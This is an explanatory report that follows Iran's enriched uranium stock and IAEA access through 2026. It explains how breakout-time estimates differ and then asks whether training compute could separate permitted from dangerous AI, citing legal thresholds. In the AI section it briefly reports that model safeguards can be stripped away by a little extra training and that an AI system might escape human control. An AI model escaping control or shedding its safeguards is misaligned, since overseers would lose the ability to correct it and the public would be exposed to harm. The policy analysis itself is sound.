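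It was much harder to tell from above what had happened to the uranium. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, Vice President Vance suggested the morning after the American strikes that Iran had moved its stock, but Trump and other senior officials indicated later that week that it had not. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio later argued that the location did not matter, because Iran no longer had the plants to use the material. The 60 percent stock likely survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

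If it did, the argument that the location doesn't matter is weak. The strikes destroyed centrifuges but did not undo the enrichment already done, and Goldston estimates that a single cascade could finish enriching enough of the uranium for a bomb in 25 days. Ruling that out would require accounting for a few hundred centrifuges, and the IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production years earlier.

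### A limit of zero that nobody can check

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal let any party to the deal restore the earlier UN sanctions by reporting a serious failure to comply, and no permanent member could veto the result. Britain, France and Germany did so in August 2025, weeks before this power was due to expire, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The IAEA's board has told the agency to report on the restored resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The UN limit on Iranian enrichment thus fell from 3.67 percent to zero while inspectors were unable to check any limit.

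Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had agreed in Cairo on September 9 on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran took no steps to carry them out, according to an agency report that November. On November 20 the board passed a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran told the agency the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

The IAEA warned Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to rule out the diversion of nuclear material. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A few days later the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to visit and Iran refused, so inspectors could not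 open the containers and weigh the contents, as they could have before June 2025.

### War and the June 2026 memorandum

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, to advise on verification. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit some nuclear sites, including the entrance buildings at Natanz. In the war that followed, Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

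In March Araghchi said Iran's enriched uranium was "under the rubble" from the previous year and that there was no plan to recover it. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless judged it unclear how both rounds of strikes had affected Iran's ability to make a weapon. In May US intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same as after the 2025 strikes, according to the Particle.news summary *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Timeline Unchanged After Strikes*. That estimate includes the time to build the device, so it cannot be compared with the estimates of a week or two from before the attacks, which did not.

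By June negotiators were discussing a long halt to enrichment, the future of the main sites, faster and broader inspections, and what to do with the uranium. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*, reports that the two sides had considered diluting the uranium in Iran instead of shipping all of it abroad. Iran could then claim to have kept it. On June 10 the IAEA's board demanded urgent access to the sites but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

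A week later Trump announced that he had signed an agreement with Iran. The Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that it waived sanctions and immediately let Iran sell its oil freely. The two governments also agreed to discuss a mechanism for handling the uranium, with a minimum of "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision, according to Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). American officials presented this as a commitment to eliminate the highly enriched stock, but the wording they released committed the two governments only to talks about how to do so. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) describes the nuclear programme as the most divisive issue between the two countries, and the agreement left it to two months of further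 negotiation.

The further Iran diluted its uranium, the more separative work it would undo. Mixing all 440.9 kg with depleted uranium containing 0.3 percent uranium-235 to reach 3.67 percent would produce about 7,800 kg of reactor-grade material and undo only about a third of the separative work. Diluting it to the natural level, as Iran did with part of its excess uranium under the 2015 deal, would undo all of the separative work.

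### November 2026

By early November there was still no final agreement, and Qatar was trying to restart talks between the two sides, with several drafts under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Iran weigh proposals as mediation efforts intensify*. Iran had sent its own nuclear proposal through Qatar, but a senior Iranian official said Iran would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

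On November 9 the broadcaster Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported a Qatari and Pakistani plan that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent. Other outlets repeated the story in different forms. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, reported in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the two countries might be close to a preliminary agreement. The Yeshiva World reported in *MAJOR U.S. RETREAT* that the United States had already accepted the cap. Neither outlet added independent confirmation.

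Four days later the IAEA told its members in a confidential report that it had been unable to verify the status of the 60 percent stock since the bombing of June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site its inspectors had visited since the bombing, most recently in September. The reactor there uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, which is among the least worrying uranium in the country.

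The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored its most enriched uranium.

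Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. On November 16 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently, and suggested that requests for access might be an attempt to learn how well American weapons had worked.

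Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the problem is real, because an accurate account of where a country keeps its uranium is also useful to anyone planning to bomb it. The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances, but this legal position does not protect Iran from an attack.

Very different accounts of Iran's programme are possible because inspectors lack access. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the Supreme Leader, said on November 15 that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for propulsion systems. This was not an official decision, and Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon. Before June 2025, inspectors could have checked such a remark against samples and measurements within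 weeks. The figure of 440.9 kg that newspapers still print is for the stock on the day the bombing began.

A return to the 3.67 percent cap, the best-known limit in the 2015 deal, would not by itself restore the one-year breakout time. Iran could comply by diluting its 60 percent uranium to that level, which would produce 7,800 kg, enough feed for nine bombs. As in 2015, an agreement would also have to limit the stockpile, so inspectors would first need to find and weigh it.

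Before the strikes, State Department officials estimated that even if Iran resumed all its commitments, breakout would no longer take a full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

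## What a breakout estimate leaves out

In May and June 2025, American estimates of how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon ranged from less than a week to three years. Most were compatible because they measured different things. A breakout estimate covers only the time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. It leaves out the work of building the weapon, any plants inspectors do not know about, and whether the country's leaders want a bomb at all.

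### Uranium, a device or a missile warhead

The shortest estimate comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment*, and the longest from American intelligence sources quoted in Lillis and Cohen's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025). In *A Strategic Window in the Central Region* (2025), General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, gave senators an estimate for several bombs. The other two figures are from CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*.

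| What Iran would have | Time needed | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium for one bomb | Probably less than one week | US military intelligence |
| Weapon-grade uranium for up to ten bombs | Three weeks | Head of US Central Command |
| A nuclear device | Three to eight months | Intelligence summary for the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| A weapon it could deliver to a target | Up to three years | Intelligence sources quoted by CNN |
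| A nuclear bomb | "Within weeks" | White House press secretary |

Iran could have been a week from having the uranium for a bomb, several months from a crude device, and years from a missile warhead. Two arms control specialists drew the same distinctions in FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*.

The White House estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. It refers to a finished bomb, as does the intelligence summary, but gives weeks instead of months. Before the war, American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build the bomb, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. A Pentagon spokesman said many national security experts thought Iran could do it in weeks, but did not name any. The White House may have given the time needed to enrich the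 uranium as the time needed to build the bomb.

A single article can contain equally varied estimates. In June 2022, Albright and Burkhard announced that Iran's breakout time was zero. They also estimated in that article that Iran could test or deploy a crude weapon within six months and put warheads on missiles in a year or two.

The total time to a weapon can be shorter than breakout time plus the time to build the weapon, because a country can do much of the work on both at once. In 2015 American intelligence agencies estimated that each would take Iran about a year and that Iran could do both at the same time, so a weapon would also take about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that building the weapon would still take about a year. By these official figures, the total time to a weapon hardly changed in seven years, although breakout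 time fell from about a year to about a week.

The shorter breakout time mattered because it gave outsiders less time to notice. In 2015 inspectors would have had most of a year to see Iran enriching uranium to weapon grade. By 2022 they might have had a week. Iran could make the other parts of a weapon on a laboratory scale, and Lincy and Milhollin warn that this work would be difficult to detect.

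Estimates of this later work vary widely. General Milley told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. An Israeli assessment leaked in June 2020 estimated six months for the uranium but about two years for the bomb, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Different answers from the same data

Analysts also disagree about how long the enrichment stage alone would take. In February 2020, Iran had 728 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 4.5 percent. From the IAEA's figures, the Wisconsin Project calculated a breakout time of at least 2.3 months, and Albright and Burkhard calculated 3.1 or 4.6 months, depending on the average enrichment.

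Much of the difference between the breakout estimates for Iran came from different assumptions about how much uranium a bomb would take. The Wisconsin Project assumed 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which Iran could make from 685 kg of its existing stock, enriched to an average of 3.6 percent. By the same method, 25 kg would require about 856 kg, which was more than Iran had, so it would also have had to enrich some natural uranium.

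Political and professional biases can widen the gap, according to Levite and Dalton (2026) in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. To get their leaders' approval, scientists inside a weapons programme may play down the risks and the work required, as Iraqi scientists apparently did when they promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible. Foreign experts, who usually come from countries that already have nuclear weapons, may judge another country's progress by their own experience, which can be decades old, and by standards of caution and reliability that the other country does not share. These biases probably matter most for the work after enrichment, because outsiders have few measurements that could correct them.

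### One bomb or several

A single bomb would be of limited use to a country that had never tested one. In 2020 the Wisconsin Project argued that Iran would have to test its first bomb to prove that it worked, which would use up all the uranium from the dash. Other countries would probably detect the dash before it succeeded, and Iran would have nothing to deter them from retaliating. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association also thought it highly unlikely that Iran would break out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one weapon.

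The Wisconsin Project therefore also estimated the breakout time for five bombs, Iran's goal when it began work on nuclear weapons decades ago. In February 2020 this was at least 3.5 years, which made a sudden dash look pointless. By June 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated about six months for five bombs, and by May 2025 Lincy and Milhollin estimated about a week.

These estimates use somewhat different methods, but those differences are far too small to explain the change. Between early 2020 and May 2025, the time for one bomb fell roughly tenfold, from 2.3 months to less than a week, while the time for five bombs fell about 180-fold. So the usual one-bomb figure was too alarming in 2020, when Iran was years from an arsenal, and later did not reflect most of the growth in the number of bombs Iran could make.

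### Secret plants

The official one-year estimate under the JCPOA assumed that Iran would use the enrichment plants it had declared to inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service. American officials thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant to make a bomb, so the best-known measure of the deal covered the less likely route.

A country that wants a bomb has good reasons not to use its declared plants. If it diverted uranium from them, inspectors might catch it early, and an enemy would know which buildings to bomb. The Wisconsin Project says no country has ever tried to rush to a bomb by diverting material from inspected sites.

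Better centrifuges make enrichment plants easier to hide. Lincy and Milhollin considered a plant with 3,000 IR-2m machines, about the number that Iran meant to install at Fordow when it was building that site in secret. The machines would take up about twice the area of a professional hockey rink. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would need at least four months to enrich enough for one bomb and 20 months for five. If Iran could smuggle in some of its uranium enriched to 20 or 60 percent, the work would take days or weeks.

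Secret enrichment in Iran is a hypothetical case, and neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of it. Levite and Dalton call this route "sneak-out" and expect it to take longer than an open breakout, though they think it would be very hard to estimate how much longer. Even a slow sneak-out could give other governments less warning, because they could not respond until someone discovered it.

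Estimates of Iran's breakout time are much more uncertain now than when inspectors visited its plants regularly. A current estimate depends heavily on a declared plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, because the June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters. Breakout could take a long time if the Isfahan plant has no working centrifuges, but only weeks if it has even one cascade of advanced machines and access to the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

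### Capability and intent

Davenport points out that every country has a breakout time, including countries that do not want a bomb. Hymans and Gratias (2013) write in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* that Japan has separated thousands of significant quantities of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop a weapon within months, but they see little public evidence that it has active plans to do so.

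The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at less than a week, and wrote in the same paragraph that the country was "almost certainly" not producing nuclear weapons. In June 2025 President Trump said Iran had been "very close" to having a weapon and dismissed Tulsi Gabbard's testimony that it was not building one. An official in Gabbard's office replied that both statements could be true, since a country can be close to a bomb without building it. This is correct, but it did not resolve the disagreement. When a reporter said the intelligence agencies had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, Trump answered that they were wrong.

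Davenport mainly criticizes breakout estimates for making a political decision look like a technical problem. Iran's breakout time fell considerably between mid-2019 and mid-2020, but Davenport saw no sign that its leaders had become more inclined to build a bomb. They said they would reverse their breaches in return for sanctions relief. Limits on enrichment can delay a bomb, but Davenport thinks preventing one also requires changing what Iran's leaders expect to gain from it.

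Davenport also warned that people might use a short breakout time to justify a military strike, and that a strike could persuade Iran to build a bomb to deter the next one. In June 2025 the White House press secretary used a short timeline this way, saying that Iran's ability to build a bomb within weeks "obviously poses an imminent threat". It is too early to know whether Davenport was right about how Iran would respond, but Levite and Dalton think Iran might conclude from the 2026 war that being close to a bomb is not enough.

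Governments still have reason to pay attention to capability. A country needs years to build up centrifuges and uranium, but its leaders can change their minds in a day, and foreign intelligence agencies may misread their intentions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "irrelevant" whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, saying Iran had everything it needed to build one. But a government that acts on capability alone could find reasons to attack many countries that have no plans for a bomb.

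### Where the nuclear threshold lies

Hymans and Gratias question whether having enough uranium for one bomb should count as the nuclear threshold at all. They wrote when Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it reached that point, while President Obama drew the line at an actual weapon. They argue that a nuclear test is a better sign that a country has become a nuclear power, for several reasons:

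- Of the ten countries generally thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, they believe only Israel almost certainly deployed them without a test.
- In the early 1990s American officials inferred from North Korea's estimated plutonium stock that it had one or two weapons. Its first test, in 2006, was largely a failure.
- Many scholars date Pakistan's arsenal to 1990, but its former president Pervez Musharraf said it had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests.

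They expected Iran to test too, since it had launched medium-range missiles and space rockets 35 times between 1998 and 2012. They compared a country with enough material for a bomb to an American football team in the "red zone", which is near the goal line but has not yet scored.

Those who favour drawing the line at producing the material reply that this is the last stage outsiders can track reliably. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, said he did not know how anyone could verify that a country at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. Hymans and Gratias answer that American intelligence would see preparations for a test, but they accept that a country could build a working weapon without testing it. A test is better evidence that a country has the bomb, but it comes too late for governments trying to stop the country from getting one.

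### What the figure is good for

Breakout time is popular largely because other measures are harder to obtain. Levite and Dalton warn that it can be very misleading, but they note that bomb material is a critical bottleneck and comparatively easy to observe and measure. The IAEA has a mandate to check nuclear material, but no international body has a mandate to check the other parts of a weapons programme. In 2021, a State Department official defended breakout time as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the negotiations.

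A breakout estimate is more dependable for comparing two deals than for predicting when a country will have a bomb. If an analyst overestimates the output of every centrifuge by a fifth, the breakout times for both deals will be too short by the same proportion, but the analyst will still correctly identify which deal gives more warning. The same reasoning applies to changes from month to month, provided the analyst uses the same method and inspectors have similar access. It fails when the comparison is between Iran in 2016 and Iran in 2026, because inspectors have lost track of the uranium and the centrifuges.

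### Questions to ask about a breakout figure

- Is it the time to produce enough uranium, a nuclear device or a warhead that fits on a missile?
- How many bombs is it for, and how much uranium does the analyst allow for each?
- Which uranium and centrifuges does it include, and when did inspectors last see them?
- Is it the fastest time possible in theory, or does it allow for preparation and breakdowns?
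- What does the analyst assume about secret plants?
- Is there separate evidence that the country has decided to build a weapon?
- How quickly would inspectors notice, and what could other governments do in the time left?
- If the figure has changed since an earlier estimate, did the analysts use the same definition and method both times?

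## What a dividing quantity for AI would have to do

The uranium limits worked, to the extent that they did, because of a few useful properties of the quantities they capped. Those properties suggest five tests for any number that would separate permitted from dangerous AI:

1. The quantity tracks danger closely.
2. Nature fixes the relation between the quantity and the danger, so it does not drift over time.
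3. Most benign uses fall below the line.
4. Outsiders can measure the quantity before anyone can do harm.
5. Getting from the permitted side to the dangerous side takes long enough for others to respond.

Uranium does not pass all five cleanly, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that the nuclear limits never met.

### How uranium scores

Enrichment is a fairly good measure of danger. A kilogram of uranium is always more useful to a bomb-maker at a higher enrichment, and below about 5 or 6 percent no amount will make a bomb. But the percentage means little without the quantity, and neither shows whether the owner wants a weapon.

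Stability is the requirement that uranium meets best. With the same feed and tails, producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes as much separative work now as it did in 1960. The number of centrifuges is a much less stable measure, because one new machine can do the work of several old ones.

A low cap on enrichment level permits most peaceful uses, except some research and naval reactors and new designs that need HALEU. A cap on enrichment capacity low enough to prevent a bomb would also prevent a country from fuelling a power reactor, which takes far more capacity.

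Inspectors can measure uranium extremely well when they have access, as they did in Iran before June 2025, but can measure very little without it.

The time available to respond depends more on the limits than on uranium itself. The JCPOA's combined caps kept Iran about a year from having enough material for one bomb, and that time fell to about a week without them.

### Which part of AI is the uranium?

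People who compare AI with uranium disagree about which part of AI corresponds to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares the two production chains. On the nuclear side, ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which a plant enriches into LEU or HEU. On the AI side, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that ends up above or below some level of capability. Training therefore corresponds to enrichment, and the finished model to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is inexact, because the material that chips process is data, and suggest comparing a chip with a centrifuge and a data centre with an enrichment plant.

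One of the co-authors, Belfield (2024), reuses the diagram in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to argue for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if they complied with international safeguards. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use items that nuclear supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, whereas enriched uranium keeps its value in storage.

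In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". In their analogy, manufacturing chips corresponds to enrichment, the chips to the enriched product, and the amount of computing to the amount of fissile material in a weapon. They would license sales, check that chips stay where their owners say they are, and verify the disposal of old ones. Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. That requires knowing where the chips are, but not a number that divides safe from dangerous models, since a group with hardly any chips would be below any plausible line.

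People use the comparison more loosely in public argument. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that computing power is like enriched uranium, and Huang called this "a lousy analogy". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Huang replied that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips, and that he recommends them to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, but his reply is a fair answer to Amodei. It does not answer anyone who compares a chip with a centrifuge, because a single centrifuge is harmless too.

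Critics of the analogy draw their own comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs. They compare chips with the means of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and the finished model with the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call computing power the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium but say the two are not equivalent.

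| Who makes the comparison | Chips | Training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues (diagram), Belfield | Yellowcake | Enrichment | LEU or HEU |
| Sastry and colleagues (footnote) | Centrifuges | Enrichment | |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Enriched uranium | | Secret weapons information |
| Patel | Enriched uranium | | Something that enables a weapon |
| Amodei | Nuclear weapons | | |
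| Klyman and Piliero | Means of making bomb material | | Nuclear bomb |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Closest to enriched uranium, but not equivalent | | |

For the purpose of drawing a line, a chip is most like a centrifuge, because it can do one job after another and doesn't store the work. A trained model is more like enriched uranium, which stores separative work already done. A developer who starts from an existing model can skip most of the computing, much as a country with uranium enriched to 60 percent can skip nearly all of the enrichment. A limit on chips therefore restricts how fast someone can train models, but it does nothing about the models that already exist.

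*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use that history as a source of concepts, as a warning about what fails, or as a precedent that makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz argues that these uses remain valid despite large differences between the two technologies, but that directly transferring a nuclear policy would require close similarity. A numerical dividing line is a direct transfer, so the critics' objections matter more here than for the analogy in general.

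### Many uses, good and bad

Huang told Patel that the same reasoning would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and even electricity. A rule could largely avoid this problem by covering only the most advanced AI chips, which by Belfield's figures make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. It would leave nearly all computers alone.

But the chips that remain are general-purpose. A data centre that could train a dangerous model might instead answer customers' questions or train harmless models. Enrichment plants pose the same difficulty.

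Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that no narrow capability or "mode" separates finished AI systems that are peaceful from those that are harmful. A system that helps scientists develop drugs, they say, could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. By contrast, they see hard lines in nuclear technology because, in their view, enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This is overstated, since some research reactors use weapon-grade uranium to make medical isotopes.

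In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich also disputes the hard lines. She writes that most proliferation crises were about where the line should be, which governments settled by negotiation. The history of the 20 percent limit supports this. Still, everyone who argued about that limit agreed that more enrichment made a bomb easier to build. Nobody has an equally simple scale for a model that can help with both medicines and poisons. Sastry and colleagues also concede that it is easier to infer the purpose of enriched uranium than that of a capable model.

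AI's wide range of uses does not by itself rule out a dividing line. The danger of uranium also depends on what its owner intends, but governments still limit it. A government could likewise restrict models that can help make neurotoxins, whatever most customers do with them. This would have greater drawbacks than limiting uranium did, because it would also affect people using the same models to develop drugs.

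A dividing quantity would have a harder time accounting for how a model behaves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero point out that others can remove these safeguards with a little more training. That could make a model much more dangerous while barely changing its total training compute. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that an AI system could escape human control. Uranium poses no such risk, and the amount of computing used to train a system would not show how likely it is to escape.

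### Copied models and hidden chips

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because taking some from a stockpile leaves less behind. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights. Anyone with access to the file can copy it without changing the original, so inspecting the original would not reveal the copy.

Sastry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the analogy, say the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about bomb design is also easy to copy, but it has often not been enough to build a bomb, because a country still needs fissile material. Weights are much more useful on their own, since a person with moderate expertise can use them without repeating the training.

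Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train, which could give other governments some warning and time to respond. Downloading or stealing a finished model gives them almost none. Chips still matter somewhat after a model spreads, because the number of copies someone can run depends on their hardware. Patel argued that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so limits on chips might prevent someone from running a million copies but not a thousand.

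Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) points out that weapons materials have unique signatures and routine inspections can find very small traces of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the passive methods they use for nuclear material.

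Belfield replies that making a model is a tangible process, even if the finished model may not be tangible. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, which would be hard to hide. Designers can also build controls into chips, which they cannot do with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that establish their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. These are good reasons to think outsiders could find the very largest projects, but they are less reassuring if a dangerous model needs only a modest data centre. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

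Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can keep chips scarce. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese companies to eventually catch up with the few firms that now dominate production. They argue that nuclear technology is different because it depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because natural uranium turned out to be more plentiful than planners expected, and the main obstacle to a uranium bomb is enrichment, which is a manufacturing skill like chipmaking. Iran acquired that skill despite years of sanctions. Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing when they say that export controls only give governments time, but the same was true of the limits on Iran.

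### No law of physics

The most basic objection is that no known law determines how much computing a dangerous capability requires. The best evidence for a close link comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests, and say the relationship has held while computing grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence that computing matters, but the tests measure general performance, not danger, and a trend over so wide a range is little help in comparing two models when one was trained with three times as much computing as the other.

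The relationship between computing and ability also changes as algorithms improve. Developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in their review of proposed agreements, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that some researchers distrust computing limits because the scaling trends are observations, not scientific laws. One proposal would have governments review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months.

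The treaty proposals in the review set their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. By comparison, Kemp's group and its opponents argued over whether to cap uranium enrichment at 20 percent or about half that.

Huang believes that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity. Huang was arguing for the right to sell chips to China, so he had an interest in playing down their importance. But if he is right, a line based on computing would have to be so low that it would also cover many ordinary projects.

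Patel answered that more computing always helps, and that the argument did not depend on "some key threshold of compute". This is a reasonable case for restricting chip sales, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a natural dividing line. Horowitz and Kahn, on the opposite side of the debate, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance.

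Governments can draw a line even where danger increases gradually. The difficulty of making a uranium bomb also changes gradually above the physical floor, and governments still drew a line at 20 percent. But they knew roughly where the floor was, and better software has not made 20 percent uranium easier to turn into a bomb. A government that chose a number for AI would have neither advantage and would need to keep revising the number as training methods improved.

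## Drawing the line by training compute

Most governments that have written a numerical threshold into AI law have based it on training compute. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26. The thresholds are not caps, since developers may exceed them, but those that do must assess risks, publish documents or report incidents.

Training compute has some of the advantages of enrichment level. It is a single figure, developers can calculate it before training starts, and a model trained with much more of it is usually more capable. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

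### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The text comes in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. The standard approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model does two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more per parameter.

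Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25

That is above the European line and below the American ones.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should include only the parameters used on each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the right count is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European line.

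Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the share of top speed the chips reached, though all four figures may be guesses.

Rules also have to specify which operations count. California counts those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although a chip can typically do at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Raman, Madkour and colleagues note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there is no standard method for measuring compute. Separative work, by contrast,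 has had an agreed formula since the 1940s.

### Why compute looked like a measure of ability

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text. The error fell smoothly as training compute rose, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Developers could use such regularities, called scaling laws, to predict roughly how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it. Regulators could treat a very large number of training operations as a sign of a capable model.

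These curves hold only while the training method stays the same, and the method soon improved. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, clearly beat its older Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, the two took similar compute, 5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats making models too large for their training text as the one real mistake in settings that developers had otherwise chosen almost optimally.

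Even so, compute was a reasonable guide for some years. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more pretraining consistently produced a stronger model, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

### What crossing a line requires

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
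|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Risk assessment, mitigation and reports of serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force | A public report on each new frontier model; a safety framework from large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |

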